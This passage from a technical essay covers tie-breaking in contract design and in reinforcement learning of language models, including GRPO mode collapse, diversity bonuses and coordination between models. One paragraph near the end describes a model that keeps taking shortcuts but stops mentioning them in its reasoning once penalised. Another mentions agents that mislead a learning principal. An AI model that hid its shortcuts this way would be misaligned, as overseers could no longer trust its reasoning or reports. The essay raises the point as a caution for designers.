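| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 1.05 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

In theory the principal should pay 1 and make a profit of 0.50. But at that payment the agent gets the same reward whether or not it rests. If it rests, the principal's profit is only 0.06, less than the 0.16 from paying nothing.

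A learning agent's behavior at this tie depends on its algorithm, as with gladiator 3. For example, an agent with an entropy bonus would work half the time, and the average profit would be 0.28. At a temperature of 0.01, raising the payment to 1.05 would make that agent work 98% of the time and increase the average profit to 0.45.

### Minimal payments and nudging

When there are many actions and outcomes, the principal can find the cheapest contract by *linear programming*, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Let P(o|a) be the probability of outcome o after action a, and b(o) the payment for that outcome. Let Q(a) be the agent's expected return from a, leaving out the immediate payment. To get the agent to choose a*, the principal minimises

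Σ_o P(o|a*) b(o)

subject to b(o) ≥ 0 and, for every other action a,

Σ_o P(o|a*) b(o) + Q(a*) ≥ Σ_o P(o|a) b(o) + Q(a)

In the example, the constraint requires the payment for success to exceed the payment for failure by at least 1, so the cheapest contract pays 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent strictly preferred a* under some contract, the principal could save money by scaling all the payments down slightly. The cheapest contract therefore always leaves a* tied with another action, unless the agent would have chosen a* without payment. The principal finds the cheapest contract for each action and picks the most profitable action.

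When the agent makes several decisions in a row, Q(a) includes payments it expects later. Ivanov and colleagues therefore alternate between finding the agent's best policy for the current contracts and finding the principal's best contracts for that policy. They prove that this process reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium after at most T + 1 rounds in a game with T steps, assuming the calculations are exact and the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor.

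In games without a fixed end, the procedure can cycle. In one example, the principal wants the agent to leave a certain state. An effort that costs the agent 1 raises its chance of leaving from 10% to 90%, so a single payment of 1/0.8 = 1.25 for leaving would be enough. But if the agent expects the same offer every time it is in that state, staying there becomes more attractive, and it now needs 1.65 to leave. Its departure is worth only 1.5 to the principal, who withdraws the offer. The agent would then accept 1.25 again, and the cycle repeats.

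Errors in the estimated values cause a different problem. If each estimate can be off by up to E, an action that looks tied with another may be worse by 2E. *Nudging* is an extra payment that makes the recommended action look better by 2E. With E = 0.01, the principal in the example would pay 1.025 and make a profit of 0.48 instead of 0.50. In the worst case, the errors cancel this margin and leave the agent indifferent again, so a cautious principal would pay slightly more.

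Nudging is expensive when the action has little effect on the outcome. If working succeeded 55% of the time and resting 45%, the same nudge would add 0.2 to the payment instead of 0.025, because the agent would collect the extra money nearly as often by resting. Errors also accumulate across steps. With ten steps, no discounting and a new error of 0.01 at each step, the error at the first step can reach 0.1. Nudging at every step could then cost 1.1 in total, even if the principal could see the agent's actions.

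Ivanov and colleagues tested their method without nudging on three random game trees, with five training runs on each. Each tree had 1,023 states, and the agent chose between a free action and a costly one ten times in a row. The principal used neural networks to learn contracts, which the researchers then tested on an agent that always responded optimally. The principal's profit was within 1 to 2% of the best possible, although it recommended the right action in only about 90% of states.

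They suggest that most of the errors were in states that the agent rarely reached or where the actions were worth about the same. That could explain why the wrong recommendations did little harm, but not why the agent accepted so many offers. An agent that responds optimally should reject any payment that is even slightly too small, and random errors would make many payments too small. Since this agent calculated its responses exactly, the test also doesn't show how a learning agent would treat a tie.

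### Promises that cost nothing

When there are several agents, a principal can sometimes change what they do without paying anything. In 2003, Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *k-implementation*, where k is the amount the principal ends up paying. The principal can't change the rules or fine anyone, but can promise payments that depend on what all the agents do. The only assumption about the agents is that they avoid dominated strategies.

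*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) gives an example in which two users each choose between a fast and a slow service. A user alone on the fast service gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same service, each gets half of what a lone user would get.

| | User 2: fast | User 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| User 1: fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| User 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

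The principal promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now always better for user 1, who gets 13 instead of 4 if user 2 chooses fast, and 6 instead of 2 if user 2 chooses slow. Slow is likewise always better for user 2. User 1 therefore chooses fast and user 2 chooses slow, so the principal pays nothing. Promises of just over 1 to user 1 and just over 4 to user 2 would have been enough.

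In general, the price of getting the players to choose a combination of strategies z is

k(z) = Σ_i max_x [u_i(x, z_−i) − u_i(z)]

Here z_−i stands for the other players' strategies in z. The formula adds up how much each player could gain by being the only one to deviate from z, so the price is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the principal can promise 2.01 to any hunter who hunts the stag alone. Hunting the stag then yields 4, compared with 3 for the hare, if the partner hunts the stag, and 2.01, compared with 2, if the partner doesn't. Both hunters therefore choose the stag, and the principal pays nothing. Offering the same bonus to every stag hunter would also remove the poor equilibrium, but the principal would have to pay it every time.

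Such promises cost nothing only once the players have settled on the intended choices. If both users of the fast and slow services started by choosing at random, the promises of 10 would at first cost an average of 5 per round. The players must also believe the promises, and the principal must be able to see their choices.

The theorem also requires every player to have at least two strategies, which rules out the gladiator game. Gladiators 4 and 5 have no choices, so the principal cannot promise a payment for a situation that it expects not to happen. To break gladiator 3's tie, the principal has to pay him some positive amount, however small.

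If z is not an equilibrium, the smallest payments that work create new ties. Ivanov and colleagues consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Paying each player 1 when both cooperate makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one. Also promising 2 to anyone who cooperates alone removes the incentive to defect when the other player defects. Each player then gets 4 if the other cooperates and 2 if the other defects, regardless of their own choice.

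Raising the promise for cooperating alone from 2 to 3 makes cooperating better than defecting whenever the partner might defect, and still costs nothing if both cooperate. But a player whose partner always cooperates remains indifferent between the two. The principal could remove that tie only by paying each player more than 1 every time they both cooperate.

### The Coin Game

In the *Coin Game*, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. A coin is worth 1 to the agent of the same colour and 0.2 to the other, so the total reward is highest when each agent leaves the other's coins alone. Agents that learn selfishly take coins of both colours. Ivanov and colleagues added a principal that recommends moves and pays agents for following them. Each payment is meant to exactly equal what the agent gives up by following the recommendation, so any agent that needs paying should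 be indifferent between following it and ignoring it.

The principal aims to maximise the agents' total reward while keeping payments low, but it gives up 1 point of the agents' reward only to save more than 10 points of payments. Ideally, its payments would make following its recommendations each agent's best choice, whatever the other agent did. Calculating such payments exactly was impractical, so the researchers trained the principal as if each agent either followed every recommendation in an episode or ignored them all. They then trained new agents from scratch with the principal's payments in place.

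On a 7×7 grid with 50 steps per episode, these agents earned about as much in total as fully cooperative ones. The payments came to just above 30% of the agents' total reward. Paying every agent a fixed share of that reward, with the same budget, worked much worse. The new agents followed the recommendations in about 80 to 90% of states, and the exceptions did not noticeably lower the total reward.

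This is encouraging, because the principal had no control over how the new agents broke ties. But the 80 to 90% figure includes moves the agents would have made without payment, so it doesn't measure how often they followed a recommendation when they were close to indifferent.

The same method failed at first on a 3×3 grid with 20 steps per episode, which should have been easier. During training, payments of about 30% again seemed enough. But the newly trained agents earned less than cooperative ones, and no more than agents that received a fixed share. They had found strategies 5 to 10% better for themselves than following the recommendations. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that the follow-all-or-ignore-all approximation caused the failure.

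The researchers then raised the payments in every state by 10% of the total reward. The agents now matched the cooperative ones, and the share of recommendations they followed rose from about 80% to about 90%. Agents that received a fixed share still fell short, even though their budget rose too. The extra payments increased the principal's spending by roughly a third, which is a lot when their purpose is only to break ties.

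### Contracts for unfriendly agents

*Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the agent picks whichever action within δ of its best one is worst for the principal. To protect against this, the principal can start with the contract for a friendly agent and give the agent a share β of the remaining profit.

Let S(a) be the principal's expected profit from action a under the original contract, and let a* be the action that a friendly agent would choose. No other action was better for the agent than a* before it received the share. It will therefore choose an action a only if βS(a) ≥ βS(a*) − δ, which means that

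S(a) ≥ S(a*) − δ/β

The principal keeps a fraction 1 − β of the profit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting β to √δ limits the principal's loss, compared with having a friendly agent, to 2√δ − δ. For δ = 0.0001, the principal gives away 1% of the profit and loses at most 0.02. For δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.19, and Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct problems with many actions where the loss comes close to this limit.

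The loss shrinks to zero as δ does, so a principal whose agent always responds optimally can do without friendly tie-breaking and lose almost nothing. The share works because it gives the agent a small stake in what the principal wants. Gladiator 3's bonus of 0.01 is such a share if the principal values a win by gladiator 4 at 1. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) also finds that the tie-breaking rule generally doesn't matter in a related problem, where the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions.

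Other researchers start from how well an agent learns. A *no-regret* learner does almost as well, on average over many rounds, as it would have done by always taking the best single action. Its average shortfall per round is its *average regret*. If the principal keeps offering the same contract, and the agent loses at least m with every wrong choice, then an agent with average regret ρ chooses wrongly in at most a fraction ρ/m of rounds, whatever learning algorithm it uses. In the example of working and resting, a payment of 1.05 gives m = 0.04, so an agent with an average regret of 0.002 rests at most 5% of the time. At a payment of 1, m is zero, and the agent could rest in every round with no regret.

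A principal may do even better by changing the contract. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study learners that favour whichever action would have earned the most in total so far. In their example, a success is worth 1 to the principal and the agent has three levels of effort:

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
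| Some | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

The best fixed contracts pay the agent either 1/3 or 2/3 for a success. At 1/3, the agent is indifferent between no effort and some effort, and at 2/3, between some effort and full effort. If the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor, both contracts give the principal 1/3 per round.

If the principal instead pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing after that, the agent makes full effort in the first half. By the end of that half, some effort and full effort have almost the same running total, about 1/6 per round played. Without payment, the total for full effort falls by 1/2 per round and the total for some effort by only 1/6. The agent therefore switches to some effort, whose total stays above zero until the last round. In the second half, the principal gets half a success per round without paying, which raises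 the average profit to 5/12.

In this example, the principal profits from how the agent learns, while the agent earns about zero. In other examples, both do better than under the best fixed contract. The advantage shrinks if the principal doesn't know how many rounds there will be, and disappears against more careful learners.

Several agents can reach different equilibria under the same contract, which creates a similar problem. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, warn that training a principal against whichever equilibrium its simulated agents reach may overestimate how well it will perform. They instead train the principal against equilibria that are bad for it, including approximate ones in which agents make small mistakes. In a simulated economy, a tax policy trained this way raised welfare by up to 15%,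 even with taxpayers not included in training. Finding the worst equilibrium is generally intractable, so the method uses approximations that have been proven to work only in certain games.

### Paying for a better language model

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) measured how far a learning agent's switching point can be from the theoretical tie. In the experiment, the agent answers questions using one of two language models. It chooses the model and how much text the model may generate, and pays for that text. The principal sees only the accuracy of the answers and gives the agent a fixed share of their value. Above a certain share, the agent should switch from the cheap model to the better one.

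For two Llama models on a set of mathematics problems, the theoretical switching point was a share of 0.367. An agent that learned by trial and error for 2,000 rounds switched at 0.409. Across ten pairs of models and question sets with a switching point, the theoretical and learned points were typically within 10 to 15% of each other. The agent switched later than predicted in six of the ten pairs. Sreenivas and Larson attribute the differences to noisy answers and the limited number of text lengths the agent could choose from.

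Offering a share slightly below the switching point can greatly reduce the principal's payoff. With the curves fitted to the two Llama models, and accuracy measured from 0 to 100, a share of 0.367 leaves the principal with 44.6 if the agent uses the better model but only 30.0 if it uses the cheap one. A share of 0.41, just above the point where the agent actually switched, leaves 42.3. By offering the higher share, the principal would give up 2.3 to avoid losing 14.6.

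A principal can also find the real switching point by experimenting. Sreenivas and Larson had one try 21 shares over 3,000 rounds, and it settled on a share close to the theoretical optimum. Their agent had stopped learning by then and could not bargain. An agent that knew the principal was experimenting could refuse low offers to get a higher one. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes research on agents that mislead a learning principal in this way.

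## Evidence from training language models

Developers now train many language models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. In this approach, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model gets a reward only after completing its answer, often 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. All correct answers are then tied, however long, clear or unusual they are.

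### Rewards compared within a group

A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, give its formula for the *advantage* of answer i:

A_i = (R_i − R̄)/(σ + ε)

R_i is the answer's reward, R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 0.26 and the wrong one about −3.9. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. When a model is right 99% of the time, 85% of its groups of 16 are all correct.

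Subtracting the group's mean works like the average-reward baseline that stopped gladiator 3's policy from drifting. But most training happens while the model still makes mistakes. Lochab and colleagues show that the more common of two correct solutions then tends to become even more common, as it does under the policy gradients described earlier. A solution that has fallen to 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16, so it is seldom reinforced. In a small simulation that started with equally likely correct answers, whichever one appeared most often by chance in the first samples came to dominate.

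*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) goes too far in calling this collapse inevitable whatever entropy bonus or penalty the designer adds. In the paper's equation, the pull towards the more common answer is proportional to the advantage. Without GRPO's division by σ, the advantage of a correct answer is 1 − P, where P is the model's overall chance of being right, so the pull weakens as the model improves. An entropy bonus or a penalty for leaving the starting model also changes the objective, and the new optimum can keep a mixture of answers. GRPO's division strengthens the pull. At P = 0.99, it raises the advantage of a correct answer from 0.01 to about 0.1.

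Ties may not be the only cause either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training eight randomly generated models that choose each symbol based only on the previous one. All eight became almost always correct and lost nearly all their variety. The model of this type that came closest, on one measure, to the ideal spread of valid outputs was valid only 43% of the time. Such a limited model can improve its accuracy by sticking to a few safe outputs, so its options aren't tied.

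### How much variety disappears

Measuring the loss requires a way to tell different solutions from different wordings of the same one. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, used five kinds of task, including graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles and Python programming, in which a program identifies the solution as well as checking it. Their measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same question use different solutions:

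1 − Σ_c q_c²

Here q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. Two equally common solutions give 0.5, and a 90% to 10% split gives 0.18. Unlike a count of distinct correct answers, this measure doesn't rise just because the model is right more often.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, using three algorithms on each kind of task, with five seeds per combination. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the Python tasks, the model at first solved 73 of 128 test questions in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by σ, the number was as low as 22.

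Some much larger models also give answers with little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct. But in 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem, both gave the same colouring. More attempts hardly helped, as 512 attempts at Python problems with several hundred known solutions on average found between one and four solutions. These tests used only finished models, so they can't show how much of the repetition came from reinforcement learning.

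A user who needs one valid colouring is no worse off when the model keeps repeating the same one, unless it turns out to be unusable. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this by collecting eight answers, removing an option from the task, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checking whether the answers were still valid. Models trained to retain several solutions were more likely to have a valid one left. Different models also produced different solutions, so combining answers from two models covered more solutions than either did alone.

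*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler task. Qwen2.5-3B had to choose 1 or 2 at random and received the same reward for either number, as long as its answer was in the right format. The runs differed in their seed and in the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

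### How large a bonus has to be

The size of that penalty matters to anyone who wants to favour one correct answer over another. With penalty weight τ, the regularised optimum derived earlier gives these odds between styles B and A:

odds of B to A = (starting odds of B to A) × exp((r_B − r_A)/τ)

Suppose the starting model uses style A nine times as often as style B. For the optimal policy to use both equally often, B's extra reward must be τ ln 9, which is 0.22 when the penalty weight τ is 0.1. The table shows how often the optimal policy uses B when the two styles are equally accurate.

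| Bonus for B | Share of B at τ = 0.1 | Share of B at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 99.96% |
| 0.22 | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 94% | Nearly 100% |

The bonus of 0.01 that decided gladiator 3's choice would barely change a language model's style at τ = 0.1. A designer therefore has to compare a bonus with both the penalty weight and the main reward. If the bonus must stay below a gap of 0.1 in the primary reward, it can't make B as likely as the alternative at τ = 0.1, but it easily can at τ = 0.01.

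If B is less accurate than A, for example right 80% of the time instead of 90%, it needs another 0.1 to make up for its mistakes, or 0.32 in all. The model would then use each style half the time and be right 85% of the time, down from 89% at the start.

GX-Chen and colleagues turn the formula into a training method that gives each correct answer y a bonus of

τ ln(ρ(z)/ρ(y))

where ρ is the starting model's probability and z is the likeliest correct answer in the batch. In the example with two styles, A would get no bonus and B would get 0.22. On the task of choosing 1 or 2, many runs with this bonus gave the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format. On open-ended questions, a version of the method raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.96 under GRPO to 4.62, with a standard error of about 0.25 on each figure. This difference could be due to chance.

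The method equalises the probabilities of individual texts, so if style B had three times as many possible wordings as style A, it would get three times the total probability. An entropy bonus favours a first move with more winning continuations for the same reason.

### Rewarding variety

Lochab and colleagues instead penalise an uneven spread of probability among correct answers. Their objective is

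ln P − τ KL(u‖q)

P is the chance of a correct answer, q is how the model distributes that chance, u is an even distribution, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. A model that is always right and spreads its answers evenly maximises both terms at once. In theory, then, even a large τ costs no accuracy, because the penalty depends only on choices between correct answers. They tested the method on five sets of mathematics problems, with these average results:

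| Model | Right in one attempt, GRPO | With the penalty | Right at least once in 64 attempts, GRPO | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

The smallest model lost 2 percentage points in single attempts, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't fully hold for a network that uses the same parameters for every question. The improvement over 64 attempts is consistent across models, although some test sets are small. The largest gain, 13 points, amounts to four questions in a set of 30.

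An ordinary entropy bonus helped much less than Lochab and colleagues' penalty. For the smallest model, it raised success over 64 attempts only from 74.8% to 75.0%. It also reduced the variety of equations in correct solutions from 0.182 to 0.154, compared with 0.215 under the penalty. An entropy bonus rewards any randomness, including random wording and mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the frequency of its solution in the group. If a group has eight answers, all correct, and six use solution A while two use B, each A gets 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B gets 1/0.25 = 4. The mean is 2, so training on the group pushes the model towards B. Under plain GRPO, the group would have no effect. But the method is meant to make each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, which suits exact ties better than near ties. If one answer is worth 1 and another 0.9, the model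 would give the worse answer 47% of the time.

A model can also keep producing varied solutions without a secondary reward. D'Aliberti and colleagues propose storing one example of each correct solution the model finds and continuing to train on all of them equally. With a model of half a billion parameters, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 90% higher than under Dr. GRPO, and the effective number of solutions was 1.9 times as large. The extra training on correct answers probably explains part of these gains. When solutions found more often were given more training, accuracy was about the same overall, but variety was lower. Equal training therefore accounts for some of the variety, though it can't help with solutions the model never finds.

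Another possibility is to modify the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a small simulated task with five seeds, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a modified penalty retained more kinds of correct answer than the alternatives did, at similar accuracy.

### Brevity and format

When a small bonus for short answers is used to break ties, GRPO's division by σ can make its effect much larger than its size suggests. Suppose all the answers in a group are correct, half are short, and each short one gets a bonus of 0.001. The standard deviation is then 0.0005, so short answers have an advantage of about +1 and long ones about −1, the same as right and wrong answers get when half the group is right. A bonus ten times smaller would have almost the same effect, as long as it was still much larger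 than ε.

This can reduce accuracy even when the bonus is well below the primary gap. Suppose long answers are right 99% of the time and short ones 98%, and each group contains eight of each. The gap is 0.01, ten times the bonus. But in 79% of groups every answer is correct, so the answers differ only in the brevity bonus. Averaged over all groups, the push towards short answers is about 40 times as strong as the push towards long ones. Dr. GRPO avoids this by leaving out the division, so the bonus keeps its intended size.

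The bonus has a similar effect when every answer in a group is wrong, because the model learns to write shorter wrong answers. Giving the bonus only for correct answers prevents this, but the problem remains in groups where every answer is correct.

Evidence about length and format in practice is limited. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, with another language model checking each idea against nine yes-or-no items. Five items, including feasibility and a sound method, were primary. The other four were layout, writing, innovation and length. The paper describes its reward as lexicographic, with the primary items first. But the printed formula adds up only the primary items if at least four of them are met, and all nine otherwise. The table compares this formula with a weighted sum that does put the primary items first.

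| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Printed reward | Primary + 0.2 × secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5.8 |

Under the printed formula, an idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones gets a higher reward than an idea that meets every item. Meeting a fourth primary item would lower the first idea's reward from 7 to 4. A weight of 0.2 works because it is below the bound of g/R, which is 1/4 here. Either the formula contains a misprint or the training reward wasn't lexicographic.

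After one round of feedback, the trained model met an average of 3.2 of the five primary items, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model. But only 18% of its ideas kept to the length limits, compared with 33% for the untrained model. *EvoIdeator* attributes the weaker result on length to the priority given to scientific quality, but two other results complicate this explanation. The trained model's first drafts met only about 1.5 primary items on average, so the printed formula would usually have counted length as much as any other item. Feedback also made ideas less likely to meet the length limits for every model tested, including those without this training. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share fell from 81% to 50%.

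Rewarding how a model's reasoning reads can change what the model discloses without changing what it does. For example, if a penalty for taking shortcuts also applies to the written reasoning, a model could avoid some of the penalty by continuing to take shortcuts without mentioning them. A designer who adds a reward for tidy or readable reasoning should therefore check the model's actions separately.

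### Language models working together

Language models that share a task can have more than one workable way to coordinate. They might split the problem into parts, or each might propose a full solution for the group to debate. Either convention could work if all the models followed it, but the team may do badly if some follow one and some the other. *DICE* argues that this is a major reason teams of models often fail to beat a single strong model that makes several attempts and keeps the best. An earlier version, from 2025, aimed for an equilibrium without specifying which one.

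The new version adds an entropy bonus whose strength can vary between models and situations. The paper proves that there is only one equilibrium if the bonus is strong enough compared with how much each model's best choice depends on the others. Under further smoothness assumptions, repeated small updates converge to that equilibrium. One form of the method only learns how to adjust the models' prompts, and the other also trains the models. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the first scored 4.3 percentage points higher on average than comparable methods, and the second 8.5 points higher.

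These gains are evidence that the methods are useful, but weaker evidence that they work by choosing an equilibrium. *DICE* acknowledges that its condition for guaranteeing a single equilibrium can be too conservative for large language models and uses it mainly as a design guide, so the guarantee may not apply to the systems tested. Better prompts or more effective training could explain some of the improvement. A single equilibrium also need not be a good one, as in the matching game where a strong entropy bonus left random choice as the only equilibrium.
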